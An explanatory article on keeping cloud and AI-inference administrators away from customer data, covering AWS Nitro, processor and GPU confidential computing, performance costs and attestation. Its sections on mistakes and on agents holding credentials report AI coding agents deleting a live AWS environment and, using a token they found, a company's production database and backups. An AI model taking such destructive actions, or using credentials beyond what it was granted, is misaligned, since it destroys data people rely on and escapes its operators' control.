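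In the hospital's case, a TEE could keep the notes from the provider while the model processes them. It would not protect a copy in a storage service whose key the provider holds, or emails in an ordinary hosted mailbox. De Bilbao gave no details of the private company's data that Microsoft disclosed, so it is unclear whether isolation would have prevented that disclosure.

France is also trying to change who the administrators are. SecNumCloud, ANSSI's certification for secure cloud services, requires protection from foreign laws. S3NS, a cloud company that uses Google's technology and is controlled by the French defence group Thales, obtained it in December 2025. The administrators of such a cloud may still be able to read customers' data, but the aim is that an American court cannot compel them to. Richard cites an estimate that certified services cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's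 uncertified ones.

### Mistakes by people with valid rights

An administrator who makes a mistake has the same access as a malicious insider, so the access system allows the action. The threat of punishment has little effect on someone who does not realise that anything is wrong. Narrow permissions, a second person's review, confirmation steps and backups are more useful. A mistake can destroy data, interrupt a service or expose data, as in Apple's example of a backup made during an outage.

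In December 2025 a mistake at AWS disrupted Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon blamed user error and "misconfigured access controls" and called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence. Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and the disruption affected only one of its two regions in mainland China. It has since required peer review for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use.

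The two accounts are largely compatible. The tool could delete the environment only because the permissions allowed it, and an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted it by hand. But Amazon's explanation doesn't rule out that the tool made a difference, since an engineer might have hesitated before deleting a live system. Memory isolation would not have prevented the deletion, because it was a permitted change that did not depend on reading anyone's memory.

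### AI agents that hold administrator credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. Companies use agents to write, test and deploy code, and some of this work requires permission to change live systems. An agent with that permission is an administrator, like the backup and deployment programs in the hospital example.

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the company lost its backups too. The deletion took nine seconds, which left no realistic chance for a person to notice and intervene.

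According to *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) by Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, the agent had found a long-lived token on a developer's machine. The token covered the whole account, not just one project or task. An agent therefore effectively has the permissions of every usable credential it can find, whatever its user intended. A person could have used the same token, but would probably have had to look for it.

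Railway's existing safeguard against accidental deletion did not cover its programming interface (API), which the agent used. When a customer deleted storage through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it. Agents tend to use the API, which lets software send commands directly, and there the same request took effect at once. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the company had designed most of the screens and tools that people use so that destructive actions were hard to trigger by accident and easy to undo.

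PocketOS got its data back, and Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API as well. The company is also reassessing how narrowly customers can limit a token's permissions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. A narrower token could have prevented the deletion, and the delay makes such a deletion reversible. Memory isolation would not have helped, because even if the database had been running in a TEE, the agent could have deleted the storage with the same valid request to the control plane.

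However, a delay cannot undo a disclosure. Together AI could replace the credential that its coding agent had published, but it could not recover the prompts that an intruder had already copied.

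## Limiting administrators through approvals, logs and systems without operator logins

Companies can restrict their own administrators without giving customers proof from the hardware that the restrictions exist. Most companies attach conditions to powerful access, such as a colleague's approval or a time limit. A more radical approach is to build servers that staff cannot log in to, as Amazon has done with Nitro, the platform beneath AWS's virtual machines.

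### Conditions on powerful access

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its job requires. In the hospital example, an engineer who restarts crashed servers could not open the bucket of saved notes. Time-limited elevation goes further by granting the engineer powerful rights only when a fault needs fixing, for an hour or a shift. AWS reports that it limits its own staff in both ways and gives them short-lived credentials.

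Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to agree before a sensitive action goes ahead. It depends on that person reading each request carefully, and someone who approves dozens a day may stop doing so. Separation of duties divides related powers among different people. At AWS, one team runs the systems that grant access and another runs the systems that monitor it, so nobody should be able to grant themselves access and then erase the evidence.

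Under customer approval, a support engineer can open a customer's resources only if the customer agrees. AWS offers a standing version of this, in which its support staff work through dedicated roles that each customer can disable. Some requests between AWS services also need cryptographic proof that the customer authorised them.

Logs are useful only if the people they record cannot alter them. According to AWS, a program on the server quickly copies events to a central system run by the security team, and the team is alerted if the program stops. AWS also bans shared team accounts so that every action can be traced to a named person. Customers benefit most from logs they can read themselves, which is how the State Department discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion.

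The table shows how far each control narrows the four routes by which administrator access causes harm.

| Control | Insider | Stolen credential | Legal order | Mistake | Who could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits what the insider can reach | Limits what the thief can reach | Little effect | Limits the damage | Whoever assigns permissions |
| Time-limited elevation | Leaves less time to act | Shortens the credential's useful life | Little effect | Leaves fewer chances to make one | Anyone who acts within the permitted time, or whoever runs the elevation system |
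| Two-person approval | Forces the insider to recruit or deceive a colleague | Forces the thief to control or deceive a second person | Little effect | Gives a colleague the chance to notice | Two people who collude, or whoever runs the approval system |
| Separation of duties | Makes abuse harder to finish or hide | Makes one stolen account less useful | Little effect | Helps if the other team checks the work | People in both teams who collude, or a manager with power over both |
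| Customer approval of support access | Closes the support route | Closes the support route | Little effect if the provider has another route | Prevents accidental access by support staff | Host administrators, who don't need the support route |
| Independent logs | Deter the insider and help to identify them | Help the company notice sooner | May reveal the access, if the customer can read them | Help with the repair | Whoever administers the logs, or anyone working beneath the software that writes them |

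These controls do little against a legal order because they depend on the company wanting to stop the person using the access. If a government compels access, the company's managers can assign the permission, supply the second approval and extend the time limit. The law may also forbid them to tell the customer.

Most of these conditions are also soft controls, like the review that someone at xAI bypassed to change Grok's prompt.

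### How Nitro removes the operator's login

Amazon launched Nitro in 2017 to remove the login that lets a conventional host's administrators read customers' memory. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a server whose main board runs customers' virtual machines, which AWS calls instances. Networking, storage and management run on separate Nitro Cards, small computers with their own chips and firmware.

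One of these cards, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and AWS's control plane. When the server starts, the Controller checks its own firmware and then the firmware on the main board. During these checks, a Nitro Security Chip keeps the main processors from starting, and it later prevents software on them from changing the server's firmware.

The Nitro Hypervisor has few functions. It starts and stops virtual machines, divides memory and processors among them, and assigns devices such as GPUs. Operators cannot log in to it because it has no networking software, general-purpose file system or shell (the program where an administrator would type commands).

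AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the Controller waits for authorised maintenance commands from the control plane, and the hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller. Neither initiates communication, and AWS treats any attempt to do so as a sign of a fault or a break-in and alerts its staff.

AWS's operators send these commands through a limited set of interfaces. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), a design review by the security consultancy NCC Group, reports that operators cannot run commands of their own choosing, install a one-off patch on a single machine, or move a customer's data elsewhere. Nitro also has no emergency procedure for switching off the protections, so its hosts have no equivalent of the break-glass sessions that worried Apple.

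Operators can still do harm, for instance by stopping a machine, and so could a thief with an operator's credentials. AWS limits the harm with access tokens that expire quickly and quotas on how many machines one operator can affect in a given period. Redford and Kuan compare the worst result of such abuse to a small hardware failure. The hospital might lose its summaries for a while, but the operator would not see the notes.

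The design also makes some repairs harder. AWS acknowledges that its staff occasionally encounter a subtle fault that they cannot examine on the live server, so they have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. AWS considers this trade-off worthwhile.

Nitro blocks access by the provider's staff but not by the developer's engineers. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers with very sensitive data to consider removing their own operators' access too.

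### AWS's claim and its contract

AWS claims that no person or system, including operators with the highest privileges, has a way to log in to a Nitro host, read an instance's memory, or read customers' data on its encrypted storage. AWS calls this a form of confidential computing, although the usual definition requires an attested TEE.

AWS also makes this claim a contractual commitment, stating in its Service Terms that its personnel have "no technical means or APIs" to read, copy, extract or modify a customer's content on a Nitro instance or on an encrypted volume attached to one. A customer could therefore sue if the statement were false, which gives AWS a reason to keep it true.

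The standard customer agreement weakens that remedy. It limits AWS's total liability, with a few exceptions, to what the customer paid for the services concerned in the previous 12 months. AWS can change the terms by posting a new version on its website. It may also access or disclose content where necessary to comply with the law or a binding government order, and it promises to notify the customer only if the law allows it to. The hospital in the example has no contract with AWS, because it buys its service from the developer.

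### What NCC Group's review covered

AWS hired NCC Group in late 2022 to test seven claims about Nitro. The claims included that no employee can log in to a host, that no maintenance interface can reach customer content on a host, and that employees cannot reach content on encrypted storage or in encrypted network traffic. The remaining claims were that the maintenance interfaces always require authentication and authorisation, that AWS always logs their use, and that hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service.

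Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supported all seven claims. They considered operators, Nitro's developers and other employees as possible attackers. They judged that even a malicious developer could not slip an unauthorised function into the system, because code must pass several people and separate checks before it is deployed.

NCC Group reached these conclusions by interviewing senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and reading AWS's documents. It did no hands-on testing and did not examine the implementation in depth. The review excluded the hypervisor, the cards and their firmware and software, and the physical security of the data centres. NCC Group said it could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS had told it or confirm that the real system matched the design.

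The review is therefore good evidence that AWS did not plan a login for its staff. It is much weaker evidence that the hypervisor contains no serious bug or hidden function, because the reviewers did not look for either.

### The same approach in managed Kubernetes

Many companies run AI services with Kubernetes, an orchestration program. Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS) runs the servers that manage a customer's Kubernetes cluster, so Amazon's engineers take on part of the orchestration administrators' role in the hospital example.

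In *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review*, Natesan and Leadbeater (2025) examined EKS for NCC Group, again at AWS's request. They confirmed eight claims, including that AWS's staff cannot open an interactive session on the servers that manage clusters or read customer content there. These servers run on Nitro, and AWS has added several of the ordinary controls. Engineers can run only commands on an approved list, with approved options. They get this access by temporarily joining an on-call group, and several people must approve any change to the interfaces. According to AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access*, customers who turn on audit logs can see the actions its staff take through the cluster's own interface.

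This too was a design review without hands-on testing. Natesan and Leadbeater did not see the code containing the list of approved commands, so they could not check whether any of those commands reveals more than it should. They also did not cover the accounts that programs use to reach the system, or who holds the credentials for those accounts. This omission is significant because programs with valid credentials have already done a lot of damage elsewhere.

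The claims also cover only "customer content", which excludes resource names, labels and access rules. AWS's engineers have some access to these for troubleshooting, and AWS advises customers not to put sensitive information in them. If the developer named a resource after a patient, the name would not have the same protection as the patient's notes.

### What AWS has proved about the Isolation Engine

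In 2026 AWS released the Nitro Isolation Engine, which puts the hypervisor's work of isolating virtual machines in a separate component. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the larger hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but can no longer directly access their memory or processor state. It must send requests to the engine, which checks each one before acting. According to Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine isolates virtual machines mainly by controlling the tables that determine which physical memory each one can use.

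The engine is small enough for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. A test checks only the cases that somebody tries, but a proof covers every case within its scope. AWS's team wrote about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked each step. Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe three main results:

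- **Functional correctness:** the engine does what its specification requires, always finishes, and makes no memory errors such as writing past the end of a storage area.
- **Integrity:** operations on one virtual machine do not change the private state of another.
- **Confidentiality:** an observer outside a virtual machine learns nothing about its private state, except what the rules allow the machine to release.

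The confidentiality proof relies on an idea called noninterference. Suppose two servers differ only in the patient note inside the hospital's virtual machine, and an observer outside that virtual machine cannot tell them apart. If the engine carried out the same operation on both and they then looked different, the observer could learn something about the note. AWS proved that, for the operations covered, the servers always still look the same.

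The proof covers the core operations for creating, running and shutting down a virtual machine, along with power management and part of memory-fault handling. Chong and colleagues list PCI device management among the functions still to be verified. This gap matters for AI because GPUs normally connect to a server through PCI. The engine is available only on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's own general-purpose processor, so a GPU server built around an Intel or AMD processor does not have it.

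Like any such proof, this one has assumptions. Saidi names two of them in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*: that the hardware works correctly, and that the compiler correctly turns the source code into a program the processor can run. Even so, the proof fills part of the gap left by NCC Group, which had not examined the hypervisor.

### What customers still have to take on trust

Nitro's restriction is technical, unlike an access rule. In the hospital example, an administrator could edit the bucket's policy, but Nitro has no setting that gives an operator a login or a view of memory. To gain that access, an insider, or a thief with an insider's credentials, would have to get new code through AWS's development process. A careless operator cannot expose a customer's memory by choosing the wrong command, because Nitro has no command that does this.

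However, AWS writes the hypervisor and firmware, signs new versions and installs them while customers' machines are running. Customers barely notice these updates, so AWS can repair security flaws quickly, but it could use the same process to install a version that copies memory. The checks that Redford and Kuan describe are meant to stop a rogue employee. They would not stop AWS itself if its leaders chose to make such a change or a government forced them to. NCC Group expressly gave no assurance about later changes of either kind.

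AWS argued to the French inquiry that a provider need supply only data it can access, but a government might demand that AWS build a means of access. Whether AWS would have to comply depends on what the law allows a government to require. AWS's claim that its design protects data from "even coerced disclosure" is therefore convincing only if nobody can force AWS to change the design.

AWS acknowledges that its customers have to trust it. In the talk *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Amazon vice president Wilson (2026) said that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust" and argued that engineers have to justify that trust. Wilson pointed to the separate hardware, the lack of an operator login, the contract, the logged interfaces and the outside review. AWS also plans to let third parties inspect the Isolation Engine's source code and proofs.

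AWS offers attestation, which lets customers verify the software in their instances and in Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated areas created from part of an instance. But customers must still trust the hypervisor. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, concludes that users must assume the hypervisor "behaves correctly and not maliciously".

Wilson is right that trust cannot be eliminated, since anyone who relies on a TEE has to trust the processor's maker. But that maker is often not the company renting out the server, whereas Nitro customers depend on AWS for protection from AWS's own staff. If outside experts could inspect the Isolation Engine's code and check its proof, customers would depend less on AWS. They would still need evidence that a particular server was running the inspected code.

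## How processors and GPUs keep the host out of memory

Nitro relies on AWS's own hypervisor to keep AWS's staff out. Server processors from AMD and Intel can also keep any hypervisor out of a virtual machine's memory. AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) do this by creating confidential virtual machines. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that AMD introduced SEV in 2017 and began shipping processors with SEV-SNP, the third generation, in early 2021. The hypervisor and guest operating system need special support for SEV-SNP, but applications run unchanged.

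If the developer in the hospital example moves its inference software into a confidential virtual machine, the provider's hypervisor still runs the server and manages the virtual machine, but it can no longer read the virtual machine's memory.

### Launch and encryption keys

On an AMD server, the hypervisor sets aside memory for the new virtual machine and passes the initial contents, usually the guest's boot firmware, to the AMD security processor. This small, separate processor is on the same chip and runs firmware signed by AMD. It computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash that identifies the code and configuration loaded into the TEE.

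The machine's initial contents are not secret, so the developer must not put its weights or passwords there. The weights stay on an encrypted disk, and the machine gets the disk key only after a signed report from the hardware has shown what the machine is running.

On Intel processors, the TDX module does a similar job. It is Intel-signed software that runs in a processor mode the hypervisor cannot enter. The hypervisor calls the module to create the virtual machine and load its first pages of memory, and the module records the measurement.

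Each confidential virtual machine gets its own random encryption key at launch. The hardware holds the key and never exposes it to the hypervisor. An encryption engine in the memory controller, the part of the processor that exchanges data with the memory chips, encrypts everything the guest writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the guest reads it back. The data is unencrypted inside the processor, so the guest's programs can compute on it normally. AMD's engines use AES, a standard cipher, with 128-bit keys, or with 256-bit keys starting with the fourth generation of its EPYC server processors.

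### Checks on who owns each page

Encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from damaging the guest. The hypervisor could overwrite memory with nonsense, or save an encrypted page and put it back an hour later. If the page held a list of revoked passwords, the guest would then use the old list without detecting the change.

SEV-SNP prevents this with the reverse map table, which records the owner of every 4-kilobyte page of memory. Each entry takes 16 bytes, so the table uses about 0.4% of the memory it covers. The hypervisor can assign a page to a guest with a special processor instruction, but it can't edit the table directly. If the hypervisor then tries to write to the assigned page, the processor raises a fault.

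The table also records where the page belongs in the guest's numbering of memory. Suppose the guest stores patient notes in its page 5, which is physically page 900 on the server. The hypervisor still controls the separate table that translates 5 into 900. If it changes the translation to 901, the processor checks the first table's entry for 901, finds that it does not belong at position 5, and blocks the access. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption* describes the result as a one-to-one mapping between the server's memory addresses and the guest's.

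The TDX module keeps its own record of page ownership and controls the translation tables for private memory. The hypervisor has to request any change from the module.

A guest marks some of its memory pages as shared because it could not send a network packet or save a file if all its memory were private. The hypervisor and devices can read the shared pages, so the guest has to encrypt network traffic and disk contents before copying them there.

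### Entering and leaving the guest

The processor switches between the guest and the hypervisor many times a second, for instance when a timer fires or the guest needs a device. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read the guest's registers while the guest is paused. Registers hold the small pieces of data the processor is working on, which may include part of an encryption key or a few characters of a note.

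With SEV-SNP, the processor saves the registers in the guest's encrypted memory before the hypervisor runs, and restores them when the guest resumes. With TDX, the TDX module saves and clears the registers. If the guest needs something from the hypervisor, it passes only the values required for that request.

The hypervisor also normally sends the guest interrupts, which are signals that make it stop and deal with an event. A badly timed interrupt could make the guest behave in ways its programmers didn't plan for. SEV-SNP therefore offers a mode in which the hypervisor can send only one kind of signal. The guest then checks what the event was and controls when to handle it.

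### What a host administrator sees and still controls

An administrator with full control of the hypervisor would get these results:

| Attempt | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Read private memory | Sees ciphertext, or a fixed value on newer processors set up to hide it | Sees a fixed value, normally zeros |
| Write to private memory | The processor blocks the write | The guest's next read of the altered memory fails, which normally stops the machine |
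| Move a private page to another guest address | The ownership check fails | The module refuses |
| Read the registers during a pause | Sees ciphertext | Sees only what the guest chose to pass on |
| Read shared memory | Sees whatever the guest put there | Sees whatever the guest put there |
| Pause or shut down the machine | Succeeds | Succeeds |

*SEV SNP*, an AMD presentation by Singh, lists availability as something the technology does not protect, because the hypervisor still allocates resources and schedules guests. An administrator can give the inference server too little processor time, disconnect its network or delete it, but none of this reveals the notes.

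The host can also observe how much memory the guest has, when it runs, and how much data it sends and receives. By manipulating the translation tables, the host can often detect which pages the guest is using. ANSSI notes that vendors do not claim to prevent attackers from drawing conclusions from such patterns.

The host also supplies the guest's virtual disk and network card, and can make them misbehave. ANSSI advises developers to treat everything from the host as untrusted, including interrupts and descriptions of the hardware. Ordinary operating systems were not built this way, because their programmers assumed that the hardware was trustworthy.

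The table describes the intended behaviour, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to break the isolation. AMD (2020) warned in its original description of SEV-SNP that readers should treat each feature as a goal rather than a guarantee.

### Enclaves that protect a single program

Intel's older technology, SGX (Software Guard Extensions), protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The developer divides the application into a trusted part, which runs in a protected area called an enclave, and an untrusted part that deals with the operating system. The enclave keeps out even the guest operating system's administrators, and the trusted code can be small enough to review carefully. But dividing an existing application takes a lot of work. ANSSI points out that many developers instead use frameworks that put the whole application in the enclave, which loses the benefit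 of keeping the trusted code small. SGX also slows programs that use a lot of memory or exchange a lot of data with devices, and it doesn't support GPUs. It can protect a small service that handles keys, but it doesn't suit a large language model.

### Why equal data produces equal ciphertext

Memory encryption in SEV-SNP and TDX is deterministic. If the guest writes the same data to the same address twice under the same key, the memory chips store the same ciphertext both times. The engine encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes and mixes the address into each block:

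C = E<sub>K</sub>(P ⊕ T<sub>A</sub>) ⊕ T<sub>A</sub>

P is the original block, C is the ciphertext, and E<sub>K</sub> is AES with the machine's key K. T<sub>A</sub> is a value the engine derives from the address A, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. Only the data changes from one write to the next at the same address.

Suppose the inference software keeps a test result in a 16-byte block. The ciphertexts below are invented and shortened:

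| Time | Address | Data | Ciphertext in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | result: negative | 4F A1 … |
| 9:05 | A | result: positive | C8 03 … |
| 9:10 | A | result: negative | 4F A1 … |
| 9:10 | B | result: negative | 71 DE … |

Someone who can see the ciphertext learns that the value at address A changed at 9:05 and had changed back by 9:10. If they know from another source that the 9:00 result was negative, they know the 9:10 result was negative too. They can't tell that address B holds the same result, because the ciphertext also depends on the address.

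Mixing in a counter that changes with every write would hide the repetition, but the processor would have to store the counters and fetch the right one each time it read memory. A 7-byte counter for each 64-byte line would use about 11% of memory, or roughly 110 gigabytes on a server with a terabyte. The processor would also have to protect the counters, because an attacker who could reset one could put back old data.

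The first version of SGX had these overheads, but only for a small protected area of memory. According to ANSSI, later versions dropped this protection to run faster and use memory more flexibly. The designers of confidential virtual machines wanted to protect hundreds of gigabytes with little slowdown, and they did not promise to stop someone who taps the memory connections of a running server. Deterministic encryption was a reasonable compromise for those goals, although on SEV-SNP a host administrator can often read the ciphertext without touching the hardware.

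### Extending the boundary to a GPU

A confidential virtual machine initially treats the GPU as an untrusted device, like a disk or a network card. This is a problem for AI, because the GPU has to work on the unencrypted weights and notes. NVIDIA's solution was to give the GPU its own protected mode, starting with the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200). This mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, the server's main processor.

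NVIDIA has published few internal details of the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of it from the driver's open-source code and from intercepted messages that the driver sent to an H100.

The host's administrator first switches on confidential mode, which takes effect when the GPU resets. The GPU then starts only firmware signed by NVIDIA and raises a firewall that blocks the host from the protected region of GPU memory and from most of the registers that control the chip. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues acted as a hostile host and read all 16 megabytes of the register space. Confidential mode cut the share of reads that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%. The host could still read 1,042 fields, and because NVIDIA doesn't document most of them, outsiders can't tell whether they are harmless.

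The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine then sets up an authenticated session with the GPU. The driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared secret that the host cannot work out from the messages it sees. They use this secret to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 in total on the H100. Before using the GPU, the virtual machine also checks a signed report that the chip is genuine and correctly configured.

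When the hospital sends a note, the driver encrypts it and places it in a shared area of the server's memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the encrypted note, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into protected GPU memory. The summary returns the same way. The host can read the buffer, but the buffer contains only ciphertext.

This encryption avoids the repetition problem of main memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the two ends mix a changing number into each message, so the same message sent twice produces different ciphertexts. Each end keeps its own count, so a recorded message fails the check if the host resends it. Counting takes little work here because messages arrive in order, whereas a processor may read any memory address at any time.

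Data is unencrypted inside the GPU, where the firewall protects it. The GPU's memory chips sit in the same package as its processor, so tapping them would require opening the package, an attack NVIDIA does not promise to stop. The GPU's arithmetic units can use only the protected region, and the units that copy data out encrypt it first. When the virtual machine releases the GPU, the chip deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before the host regains access.

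Confidential mode also closes some routes that data-centre technicians normally use. Servers usually have a separate management controller that lets staff log in remotely, update firmware and inspect the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that a GPU in confidential mode gives this controller only basic information about the card's health. In this mode, the GPU also disables debugging connections and performance counters, because they could reveal what the chip is doing.

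Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU, but the host could still read most of the accompanying metadata. A hostile host could use this metadata to follow the sequence of commands, and might be able to repeat or skip some of them by changing it. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata too.

### Several GPUs in one confidential machine

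Large models need more memory than one GPU has, so developers split them across several GPUs joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between its chips. Confidential computing now supports this, and NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists configurations with several GPUs for the H100, the H200 and the newer B200. Older accounts often state that it supports only a single GPU, which was true of the first releases for Hopper. Gu and colleagues could not use more than one GPU on their test server.

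Hopper and Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, protect these groups differently. On Hopper, Protected PCIe mode gives one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not the traffic between GPUs over NVLink. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. No other customer's virtual machine uses those links, so the main danger is physical access to the hardware. A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that an attacker with such access could compromise the data, but adds that equipment for reading NVLink may be hard to obtain.

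Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic as well. Software support arrived after the chips did, which probably explains some of the outdated statements. In another thread on NVIDIA's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user could not get NVLink to work in a confidential machine with eight GPUs and learned that support would come in a later release. A later post in the thread confirms that eight B200s work with full encryption on driver version 590.

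The next generation of hardware extends the protected boundary beyond a single server. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a rack in which 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs form one protected domain.

In NVIDIA's reference design for confidential containers, every GPU on a server must belong to the same confidential virtual machine, so two customers can't share an eight-GPU server. Bounce buffers also slow the link between CPU and GPU. A newer standard, TDISP, lets a device that has passed the guest's checks read and write the guest's private memory directly, but the CPU, the GPU and their software must all support it.

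### How much speed the protection costs

These protections slow ordinary CPU programs only slightly. On AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, SEV-SNP reduced performance by about 4% in a general test of integer arithmetic and by about 2% in tests of Java programs and financial calculations.

The results for AI vary much more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares workloads run with and without TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode, using the same disks and the same server, which had two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200s. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a similar test on a B300, a later Blackwell chip. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a single H200 with TDX on a pre-production server. EnclaveX, a system for protecting individual applications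 inside a confidential virtual machine, added no measurable delay beyond that of the confidential machine.

The table gives the main results. A token is a word or part of a word, and throughput is the number of tokens produced per second.

| Test | GPUs and model | Workload | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | Throughput 2.8% to 3.6% lower |
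| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, same model | Same | Throughput 1.5% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | Throughput 14.4% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 64 requests | Throughput 38.9% lower, first token 58% later, 51% more time per later token |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | 1 to 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | No measurable change in throughput |
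| NVIDIA | B300 server, Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 requests, 1,024 or 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | Throughput 1.0% to 7.5% lower |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 64 requests, 128 tokens in, 128 out | 35.2% to 73.9% more time between tokens |

Asad and Grunseid traced most of the slowdown on a single GPU to the commands the CPU sends it. In confidential mode, each command took about 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45 because it had to travel over an encrypted channel. With a 9-billion-parameter model and eight simultaneous requests, the software sent about 185 commands for each round of new tokens. The extra 12 microseconds per command added more than 2 milliseconds to a round that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

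Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a whole sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single instruction, so that the delay occurs far less often. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Standard serving software also tends to wait while each new token is copied back to the CPU, and Asad and Grunseid used a modified version that does the copying in the background. They put the remaining slowdown on one GPU at under 1%, which is slightly too low, since the median across ten combinations of prompt and reply length was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

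Encrypting NVLink slows work that runs across several GPUs, and software can reduce the slowdown but not remove it. When developers split each layer of a model across GPUs, the chips must combine their partial results after every layer. Encryption reduced the speed of one common way of doing this from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. The paper reports a 10% loss, but its figures imply about 16%. Reading a prompt requires large exchanges of this kind, while writing a reply requires many small ones, which encryption barely slows. Longer replies therefore spread the delay from reading the prompt over more tokens.

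The hospital sends long notes and wants short summaries, so its workload is closer to the 14.4% result than to the 3% one. Even so, a loss of that size is far smaller than the roughly 10,000-fold slowdown of homomorphic encryption. The developer could also reduce the loss by using fewer GPUs, if the model fits on them. On MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s delivered 94% of the throughput of eight and lost less to encryption.

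Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange data constantly. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 11% longer for one model and 13% longer for another. They summarize the slowdown as 10% to 13%, but that range excludes a test with FP8, a compact number format that speeds up arithmetic, in which each step took 24% longer.

Schambach and colleagues report much larger penalties, but for a small model with short prompts and replies, which gave the GPU little computing to do between encrypted transfers. The penalty shrank as they added work: the extra time between tokens fell from 73.9% with one request at a time to 35.2% with 64 at once, and the extra wait for the first token fell from 38.3% to 11.2% as prompts grew from 32 to 1,024 tokens. They also report throughput "overheads" of 62.8% to 35.0%. Judging by the delays, these are probably increases in time per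 token, which would mean that throughput fell by about 39% to 26%.

The software and the workload seem to affect throughput in confidential mode at least as much as the generation of the chip does. Asad and Grunseid's B200 lost 34% to 39% of its throughput on a model of the same size with unmodified software, so these tests don't show that Hopper is far slower than Blackwell in confidential mode.

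Checking the hardware's signed reports adds little to this overhead, because a service normally does it once at startup. Schambach and colleagues measured about 1.2 seconds for the CPU and GPU together, with the verifier on the same server.

Confidential mode may slow models more when they are spread over several servers. It stops GPUs from exchanging data directly with network cards, so the data has to pass through the CPU and its slower encrypted buffers. Asad and Grunseid describe this obstacle but did not measure the slowdown.

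## How attestation proves what is running and releases keys

Memory isolation protects whatever software the host starts, even if it is the wrong software. In the hospital example, the provider's administrator still launches the confidential virtual machine and supplies its initial contents. The administrator could add a line to the inference software that sends every patient note to an outside address, then launch the altered version inside a TEE. The processor would keep the hypervisor out, but the software would still leak the notes over the network. The administrator could also run the correct software in an ordinary virtual machine and tell the developer that it was confidential. Either service would look like the real one to a developer connecting remotely.

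Remote attestation is meant to expose both tricks. The hardware records what the host loaded and signs the record. The developer and the hospital check the signed record before they hand over anything secret.

### Measuring the software

The measurement that AMD's security processor or Intel's TDX module takes at launch is a 384-bit hash, a short number computed from any amount of data. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second program with the same hash.

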